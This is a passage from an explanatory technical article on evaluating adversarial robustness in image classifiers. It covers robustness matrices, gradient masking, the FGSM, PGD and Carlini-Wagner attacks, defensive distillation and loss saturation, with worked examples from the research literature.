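# Detecting gradient masking by testing each defence against FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks

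## What does a table of defences against attacks measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Typically the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many ways of training classifiers to withstand such changes, and they often compare them in a table called a robustness matrix, with training methods down the side and attacks along the top. Each cell gives the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under that attack.

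A high number in a cell can mean either that the classifier is hard to fool or that the attack went wrong. Many attacks follow the gradient, a set of numbers showing how the classifier's error responds to small changes in the input. Some defences make the gradient useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, put the literature on adversarial examples at more than 3000 papers and remarked that it was often unclear which defences improve robustness and which only defeat the usual attacks.

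### Gradients and budgets

A classifier takes an input $x$, here a list of pixel values, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a classifier with weights $\theta$ does on $x$ when the true label is $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

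An attacker can use the same method but hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Shifting every pixel value in the direction given by the sign of its number raises the loss, at least for small shifts. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one such shift, projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many small ones, and the Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

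The attacker must stay within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the summed squares, may not exceed $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Croce and colleagues set the budgets at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget, while changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the $\ell_2$ budget but is about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

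A threat model consists of the attacker's budget and what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the target's outputs or adversarial examples made on another model, and the latter is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks often work, even between networks with different architectures and training data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) adopts Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold up against someone who knows exactly how it works.

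### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on images as they come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker alter each image first:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad M(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

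Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the images come from, $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes within the budget, and $M$ is the highest loss that any of those changes can produce on one image. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that produces the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

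If training drove the inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed perturbation $\delta$ can cause, close to zero on every image, no allowed perturbation would fool the network on those images. Computing this maximum exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, because the loss has many separate peaks as $\delta$ varies. Researchers therefore use an attack to approximate it. FGSM gives a crude approximation and PGD a better one.

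Adversarial training then runs in a loop that attacks a batch of images using the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and updates the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the update. Roughly, if $\delta$ attains the inner maximum, then a step in the weights that lowers the loss at $x+\delta$ also lowers the maximum. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold here, since the networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

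The same algorithm can therefore appear in the table as both a defence and an attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD with 7 steps and then tested it against PGD with 7 and with 20. This is convenient but a little worrying, because training uses only the attack's estimate of the true inner maximum. The network can lower that estimate by becoming robust or by becoming a function on which that attack works badly. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe the estimate as a surrogate objective and worry that a model may do well on it without doing well on the real one.

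### What a cell holds

Take models $f_1, \dots, f_m$, attacks $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and $n$ test images $x_t$ with true labels $y_t$. Write $a_j(f_i, x_t)$ for the image that attack $j$ returns when someone aims it at model $i$, starting from $x_t$. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$R(i,j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i\big(a_j(f_i, x_t)\big) = y_t\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A white-box attack starts afresh for every row, because it needs that row's gradients. A transfer column can reuse one set of images made on a fixed source model. The clean-accuracy column is just the attack that changes nothing.

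What people want from the table is robust accuracy, the fraction of images on which the classifier is right for *every* perturbation in the allowed set:

$$A(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x_t + \delta) = y_t\right]$$

Computing $A(i)$ exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks when the budget is an $\ell_p$ ball, as Croce and colleagues note, so nobody expects an efficient general method. An attack produces just one candidate $\delta$ per image. An image that survives every allowed perturbation must also survive that one, so $A(i) \le R(i,j)$ for any attack that keeps to the budget. On the images tested, a cell can therefore be higher than $A(i)$ but never lower. This assumes a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input; with a randomised one, the definition of robust accuracy changes. Certification methods prove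 lower bounds on $A(i)$, which are often far below the true value.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that "robust accuracy" in practice means accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed number of steps, and that the result is sensitive to how the attack is configured. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD, 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and 46.8% under PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Its accuracy on those images under the worst allowed perturbations is unknown but at most 45.8%. The other three attacks give looser upper bounds on it.

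This is why the minimum of a row is a better measure than its average. The average accuracy under those four attacks is 49.7%, which is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy but a looser one. Counting the clean column as a fifth attack raises the average to 57.2%, so adding weak attacks to the table can make a defence look better. Adding a column can't raise the minimum. Croce and colleagues list average-case reporting among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that tested many combinations of attacks and defences.

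### The worst case for each image

A set of attacks can still do better than the row minimum, because different attacks may succeed on different images. Suppose there are ten test images, and the classifier gets all of them right when they are unaltered. Attack A breaks images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B breaks images 3, 4 and 5.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
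| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Survives both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |

Both cells of the matrix read 70%. So do the row average and the row minimum. Yet an attacker who tries A and then B on each image, and keeps whichever works, leaves the classifier right on only five images out of ten. Writing $W(i)$ for this per-image worst case,

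$$W(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \min_{j} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i\big(a_j(f_i,x_t)\big) = y_t\right], \qquad A(i) \le W(i) \le \min_j R(i,j) \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} R(i,j)$$

The cells alone don't determine $W(i)$. If B had also broken images 1, 2 and 3, the worst case would be 70%; if it had broken 4, 5 and 6, the worst case would be 40%. The cells would be 70% either way. The matrix doesn't record the overlap between attacks, so an evaluator has to keep the per-image results. Carlini and colleagues recommend this, though they add that in practice the single worst attack often comes close to the per-image figure. *RobustBench* measures the per-image worst case with its standard suite, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones.

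The inequalities assume that all the columns share a threat model. If the budgets differ, the minimum instead bounds accuracy against an attacker who may choose any of those budgets, which is also worth measuring. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the error rate against an attacker who picks the worst perturbation type for each input. This rate is never lower than the average error over the types, and it can be much higher. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, evaluated 16 defended models against 9 types of attack at 20 strengths each. They found progress in average performance across attacks, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

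If a defence is claimed to be robust to small $\ell_\infty$ changes, an attack that succeeds with another kind of change doesn't disprove that claim. Low accuracy against such an attack also doesn't show whether the defence masks gradients. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) gives a clear example from malware detection. Training detectors on MalGuise, which rewrites a program's binary code in a few places while preserving its structure, gave no robustness to PGD, which makes small changes everywhere in an image of the program. Training against PGD didn't reliably help against MalGuise either.

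### Examples that exist and examples that an attack finds

An attack tries only a few of the perturbations $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, so its failure does not show that no adversarial example exists within the budget. A very small change to the classifier can make an attack miss an example that does exist. Suppose a classifier labels a one-pixel image "bright" when the pixel value $x$ exceeds 0.5, using the score $x - 0.5$. An attacker who starts at 0.52 follows the gradient down to 0.49 and flips the label. If the classifier instead rounds $x$ to the nearest hundredth before computing the score, the score becomes a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM moves by $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it returns the original image. PGD repeats the same zero step and does no better unless it happens to start on the far side of the boundary.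 The attack columns would show perfect robustness, even though moving from 0.52 to 0.49 would still flip the label.

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016; conference version 2017). They used it for defences that construct a model that "does not have useful gradients", for example by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example.

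Papernot and colleagues also demonstrated gradient masking in defensive distillation, a then prominent defence that trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. FGSM did poorly when run directly on a distilled digit classifier. So they trained a separate, undefended network to imitate the distilled one's labels, ran FGSM on the imitation, and used the resulting adversarial examples against the distilled classifier. This worked at all three settings of the defence they tried. The distilled classifier was still vulnerable, but its own gradients were a poor guide to adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues suggest that distillation shrinks the gradients in small neighbourhoods around the training points, which would explain why an undistilled copy's gradients were more useful.

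Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk measured under that attack. If risk is the error rate, obscurity equals $R(i,j) - A(i)$, the amount by which a cell in the table overstates the defence's true adversarial accuracy. Nobody can compute it exactly, because $A(i)$ is unknown, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. For one ImageNet defence, a denoiser that cleans the image before classification, accuracy fell from 75% under the original evaluation to 0% under theirs, so the original figure was 75 percentage points too high.

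Obscurity is broader than gradient masking, since an attack with too few steps also leaves a gap between measured and actual robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Definitions of masking have loosened somewhat since Papernot's. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts gradients as masked if they are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended it. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that the defence's design makes inevitable. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which seems right, because a gradient that guides an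 attack poorly can still be of some use.

Gradient masking can also arise without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, two of the trained networks returned gradients of exactly zero during attacks. The models had become so confident, often giving one class a probability of 1 and the other 0, that the gradients were too small for the numerical precision of the software and graphics hardware.

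## How do the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks work, and where does each fail?

A gradient of exactly zero, like those from the ballot classifiers, stops FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Other obstacles stop only some of these attacks, depending on how each attack uses the gradient and which loss it differentiates.

### FGSM

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves every pixel value up or down by the whole budget:

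$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero.

If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no attack within an $\ell_\infty$ budget could do better. Take an image with three pixel values, a linear loss with gradient $g = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. FGSM makes the change $\delta = (0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, and the loss rises by

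$$g \cdot \delta = 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08 = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert g \rVert_1$, the $\ell_1$ norm, is the sum of the absolute values, here 0.8. Pixel $i$ can add at most $\varepsilon |g_i|$, so 0.08 is the maximum. Moving along the gradient itself, scaled to fit the same budget, gives $\delta = (0.1, -0.04, 0.02)$ and a rise of only 0.06, because it leaves much of the budget for the second and third pixels unused.

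The effects of small pixel changes add up over the whole image, so faint changes can do a lot of damage. With 3072 pixel values and an average absolute gradient of 0.01, an FGSM step of 8/255 raises a linear loss by about 0.96. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

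Real losses curve, but FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point, so it can overshoot. Suppose that moving a pixel by $\delta$ changes the loss by $10\delta - 120\delta^2$. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ moves the pixel by 0.1 and lowers the loss by 0.2. A shift of about 0.04 would have raised the loss by about 0.2.

FGSM is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong label than when any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested a targeted version of FGSM, which takes a single step to lower the loss for the chosen label. They tried many values of $\varepsilon$ for each image and counted a failure only if none worked. On undefended networks with randomly chosen targets, FGSM succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, while an iterative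 version succeeded on 100%, 100% and 99%. When any wrong label would do, one step was enough for every ImageNet image.

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so very small gradients are a problem only if the computer rounds them to zero. Otherwise, dividing the whole gradient by a billion gives exactly the same adversarial image.

### PGD

PGD takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

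$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed region. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it clips every pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1. A pixel that starts at 0.50 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$ goes to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, which the projection cuts back to 0.60. If the gradient changes sign there, the next step takes the pixel back to 0.56. On the curved loss above, PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches $\delta = 0.04$ and then alternates between 0.04 and 0.05, close to the peak that FGSM overshot.

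PGD's step size has to suit its number of steps. Steps that are too large keep overshooting the point of maximum loss, and a few tiny steps never reach the edge of the allowed region. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel can therefore move 0.4 in total, which is enough to take it from the centre of its allowed range to either end, but not from one end to the other.

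That second distance matters because their PGD doesn't start at the original image. It starts at a random point within the budget, in case the gradient at the original image is flat or misleading. FGSM can take a random first step too. An evaluator can also restart PGD from several random points and count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every run. Mądry and colleagues report these accuracies for an MNIST network that they had trained against PGD:

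| Steps per run | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Using twenty starts lowered accuracy more than adding 60 steps did, but it took twenty times as much computation, while the longer run took two and a half times as much.

Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing much by running it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at points far apart but had similar final losses, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD, and called PGD a universal first-order adversary. They allowed that a few isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

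The conjecture is plausible for the networks they examined, which they had trained either on clean images or against PGD. It applies poorly to a classifier with masked gradients. If a defence rounds its inputs, every PGD run ends where it began, and the final losses could be just as tightly clustered. Agreement between restarts therefore shows only that PGD gives consistent results, and it may be failing every time.

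### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD searches for a high loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change, while the original Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. Written directly, the Carlini-Wagner problem is to minimise the length of $\delta$ while ensuring that the classifier labels $x + \delta$ as $t$ and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

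Gradient descent can't work with the first condition, because a label changes all at once. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a loss on the logits $z_i$:

$$h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner difference is the lead of the strongest rival class over the target. If the logits are 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", and the target is "dog", then $h = 3$. It falls to 0 when "dog" draws level. The attack then minimises

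$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot h(x + \delta)$$

where the constant $c$ sets how much a wrong label is worth relative to distance.

The parameter $\kappa$ controls how confidently the classifier must be wrong. At $\kappa = 0$ the loss stops falling once the target class's logit matches the largest other logit, so the attack ends at the decision boundary. At $\kappa = 20$ the loss keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 20. The resulting change is larger than needed to fool the attacked network, but more likely to fool a different one. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and tested examples made on one against the other. The success rate rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off near 100%.

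To keep the pixel values valid, the attack doesn't search over $\delta$ at all. It searches over new variables $w_i$ and sets

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, any value of $w_i$ gives a pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step, as PGD does, can disrupt optimisers with momentum, because it moves the image from where the optimiser left it. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, because once a pixel has gone well past 1, its derivative is zero and it stays there. With the logit loss, however, Carlini and Wagner found little difference in quality between the three methods.

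The choice of $c$ matters more. Suppose a single number $\delta$ describes the change, the rival's lead is $1 - 5\delta$, and $\kappa = 0$. The attack minimises $\delta^2 + c\max(1 - 5\delta, 0)$, and the label flips at $\delta = 0.2$. With $c = 0.04$ the minimum is at $\delta = 0.1$, short of the boundary, because going further would increase the distance term more than it reduces the loss term. With $c = 0.08$ the minimum is at exactly 0.2. A larger $c$ gives the same minimum, but in practice the loss term then dominates the gradient, so gradient descent does little to keep the change small. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes.

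A binary search finds the smallest $c$ that works, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions used 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. This takes 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target, compared with 20 for a single run of 20-step PGD. They also suggest several random starts, since gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

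The Carlini-Wagner attack found an adversarial example for every image tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For random targets, the average $\ell_2$ length of the change was 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. The attack still needs logits that respond smoothly to the input. If a classifier rounds its pixels first, both the logits and the loss are flat, so the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD both stall.

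### Two attacks called "CW"

A "CW" column in a table of $\ell_\infty$ attacks often does not measure the smallest change needed to fool the model. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, took only the loss from Carlini and Wagner and optimised it with PGD, keeping PGD's fixed budget and projection. Their "CW" results are accuracies at that budget, and "CW+" is the same attack with $\kappa = 50$.

The original Carlini-Wagner attack returns a distance for each image. Suppose it finds changes of length 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on five images, an average of 0.48. To put this result in a robustness matrix, an evaluator has to choose a budget and count the images whose distance exceeds it. A budget of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 40%, and a budget of 0.25 gives 80%. Without a budget, the accuracy would be 0% because the attack succeeded on every image, and that figure would not measure robustness to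 small changes. Papers should state whether they ran this attack or the version that measures how many images survive at a given distance.

The attacks can also use different norms. The best-known Carlini-Wagner attack measures distance by $\ell_2$. The original $\ell_\infty$ version also minimises distance, but the $\ell_\infty$ norm depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so gradient descent ends up shrinking the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the attack gets all the changes below it.

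The attack in a "CW" column can be weaker than PGD with cross-entropy. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, accuracy was 94.0% under 40 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 93.2% under 40 steps with cross-entropy. Setting $\kappa$ to 50 made almost no difference, at 93.9%. The gap was much wider in the CIFAR-10 transfer tests, where Mądry and colleagues made the examples on a separately trained copy of the network. Accuracy there was 78.7% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 64.2% with 7-step PGD, probably because examples that barely cross one network's decision boundary are often classified correctly by another.

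### Why cross-entropy can stall

The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum. With two classes, only the gap $m = z_y - z_o$ between the true class and the other one matters:

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

So the cross-entropy gradient is the gradient of the gap multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident. For a loss on the logits, such as $-m$, this factor has constant size.

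| Logit gap $m$ | Size of factor, cross-entropy | Size of factor, logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.00000000000000000000019 | 1 |

In exact arithmetic, this wouldn't affect FGSM or PGD with two classes, because they use only the sign of the gradient, which is the same for both losses. With more classes, the gradient directions can differ because cross-entropy includes every rival class, weighted by its probability.

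Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. At a gap of 5 this is plenty. At a gap of 50 the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1, and something rather nasty happens. Software computes the gradient as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + p_o\,\nabla_x z_o$$

and the first term is now zero, while the second survives because 32-bit numbers can be very small as long as they stand alone. Suppose that raising a pixel by one unit would raise the true logit by 0.3 and the other by 0.1. The attacker should lower this pixel, since raising it widens the gap. But only the second term is left, it is positive, and FGSM raises the pixel. The attack moves the wrong way, even though the gradient isn't zero.

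Beyond a gap of about 87, $p_o$ drops below $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, the smallest positive number that the format stores at full precision. Software or hardware may then treat $p_o$ as zero, and from a gap of about 104 it always becomes zero. When $p_o$ is zero, the whole gradient is zero too.

An attack that weighs loss against distance works less well even without rounding. The weight on the loss, $c$, must be large enough to offset the tiny gradient at the original image, or the attack won't start moving. As the image approaches the decision boundary, the gradient grows and the same $c$ becomes far too large. For one such loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000.

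They also compared two versions of the same formula, the rival class's lead over the target class, one using probabilities and the other using logits. Even on an undefended MNIST network with random targets, the probability version succeeded only 44% of the time, while the logit version succeeded every time.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation pushes the logit gap far beyond 50 as a side effect of how it trains the network. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the exponentials:

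$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the class probabilities it outputs for each training image. A second network with the same architecture then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

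In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) hoped that distillation would make the classifier smoother. They showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities. They argued intuitively that the smoothness would survive the return to $T = 1$ because the weights stay the same, and said that this argument needed further formal analysis.

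The defence did well in their tests, which used a saliency-map attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, with up to 112 changes per image. With 900 attempts on each network and $T = 100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defence also reduces the success of FGSM.

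In Papernot and colleagues' measurements, distillation at $T = 100$ raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient smaller than $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. They ran their computations in 32-bit precision, which can't properly store values that small, so for most images the attack had little or no gradient to use. They interpreted the small gradients as evidence that distillation had reduced the model's sensitivity.

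The smoothness argument is flawed because the logits don't stay fixed. During training the softmax divides them by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. If two logits differ by 5 after the division by 100, they differ by 500 at temperature 1, and the factor in the cross-entropy gradient is then about $10^{-217}$.

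Carlini and Wagner fixed the saliency-map attack by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. This change and a simpler rule for choosing pixels raised the attack's success rate on a distilled MNIST network from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 4.7% of the pixels changed on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They warn that this comparison isn't quite fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit the distilled network, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

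However, using logits isn't enough for an attack to succeed. The original saliency-map attack uses them, and it also failed on distilled networks. It gives equal weight to a change in any logit, even that of a class the network has almost no chance of predicting. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the logit of such an unlikely class by 15, the attack does not change that pixel. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences. The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids the problem because it compares the target's logit only with the highest logit among the other classes.

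That attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For random targets, the average $\ell_2$ change was 2.2 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.76 and 0.33 without distillation. Carlini and Wagner call this only slightly worse for the attacker and conclude that distillation has almost no value. That conclusion seems a bit strong for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled and tests with a small fixed perturbation budget could well show some benefit. On MNIST, they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and distance (a correlation of −0.05), although the saliency-map attack became steadily less successful as the temperature rose.

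The clearest evidence that the loss caused the failure comes from an older attack, which uses the L-BFGS optimiser to minimise distance plus cross-entropy. This attack failed on distilled networks because its gradients were zero. It no longer failed when Carlini and Wagner kept the optimiser but replaced cross-entropy with their logit loss.

FGSM also failed at first because of zero gradients, but dividing the logits by $T$ did not make it work, and Carlini and Wagner write that they cannot explain why. Restoring a usable gradient doesn't guarantee that a single step along it will succeed.

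### Saturation without a defence

The networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* reached the same state through ordinary training. They classify greyscale images of ballot bubbles, each 40 by 50 pixels, as filled or blank. The researchers trained each type of network on two sets of images. The simple set held only blank and filled bubbles, and the larger one added more than 420,000 artificial marks near the borderline between them.

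The gradient disappeared for one of two similar-looking borderline marks. For that mark, the logits of a ResNet-20, a common image network, were 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of about 98. The smaller probability should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but it came out as zero, and so did the gradient. For the other mark, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, and the gradient was not zero. The researchers point out that a random start doesn't reliably solve this, since the gradient can be zero again at later steps.

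They then attacked the ResNet-20 trained on the larger set, using 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that it had classified correctly. APGD in the table is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack and loss | $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | $8/255$ | $16/255$ | $255/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
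| APGD, logit loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker change any pixel to any value. The attacker can therefore replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so no useful classifier can have a robust accuracy of 16.6% at that budget. The APGD figures with cross-entropy also cannot be true robust accuracies, because they rise with the budget even though a larger budget still allows every smaller change.

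The loss in the last row comes from the difference of logits ratio, which belongs to the AutoAttack suite. The original divides the gap between the true class and its strongest rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. A classifier with two classes has no third logit, so the researchers kept only the numerator:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$$

As they observe, this is an untargeted form of the Carlini-Wagner loss without $\kappa$.

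Changing the loss made a difference mainly where saturation was a problem. A linear classifier produced no zero gradients on the bubble images, and its accuracy was the same with both losses at every budget. For the ResNet-20 trained on the simple set, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 100% even at 255/255. Zero gradients had hidden a total failure at that budget, where the logit loss reduced accuracy to 0%. At 8/255, however, accuracy was 100% with either loss, and at 32/255 the logit loss still left 92.1%.

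## How is a robustness matrix read, cell by cell?

In the ballot results, the warning was that accuracy rose with the budget. Most other warnings come from comparing cells along a row, and a small CIFAR-10 matrix by Mądry and colleagues contains several. They used three methods to train a ResNet with layers ten times the usual width, then attacked each version on all 10,000 test images. The budget $\varepsilon$ is 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

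| Training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (clean images only) | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

### Accuracy above the clean score

The FGSM-trained network correctly classifies 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of images altered by FGSM. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack never raises accuracy above the clean score. The 4.8-point increase means that the network misclassified at least 480 images when they were clean but classified them correctly after FGSM altered them.

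This can happen because FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient. The perturbation can therefore reveal information about the label, and a network trained on such images can learn to use it. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking and attribute it to FGSM producing a very restricted set of examples, which the network can overfit. Taking a small random step before FGSM made almost no difference.

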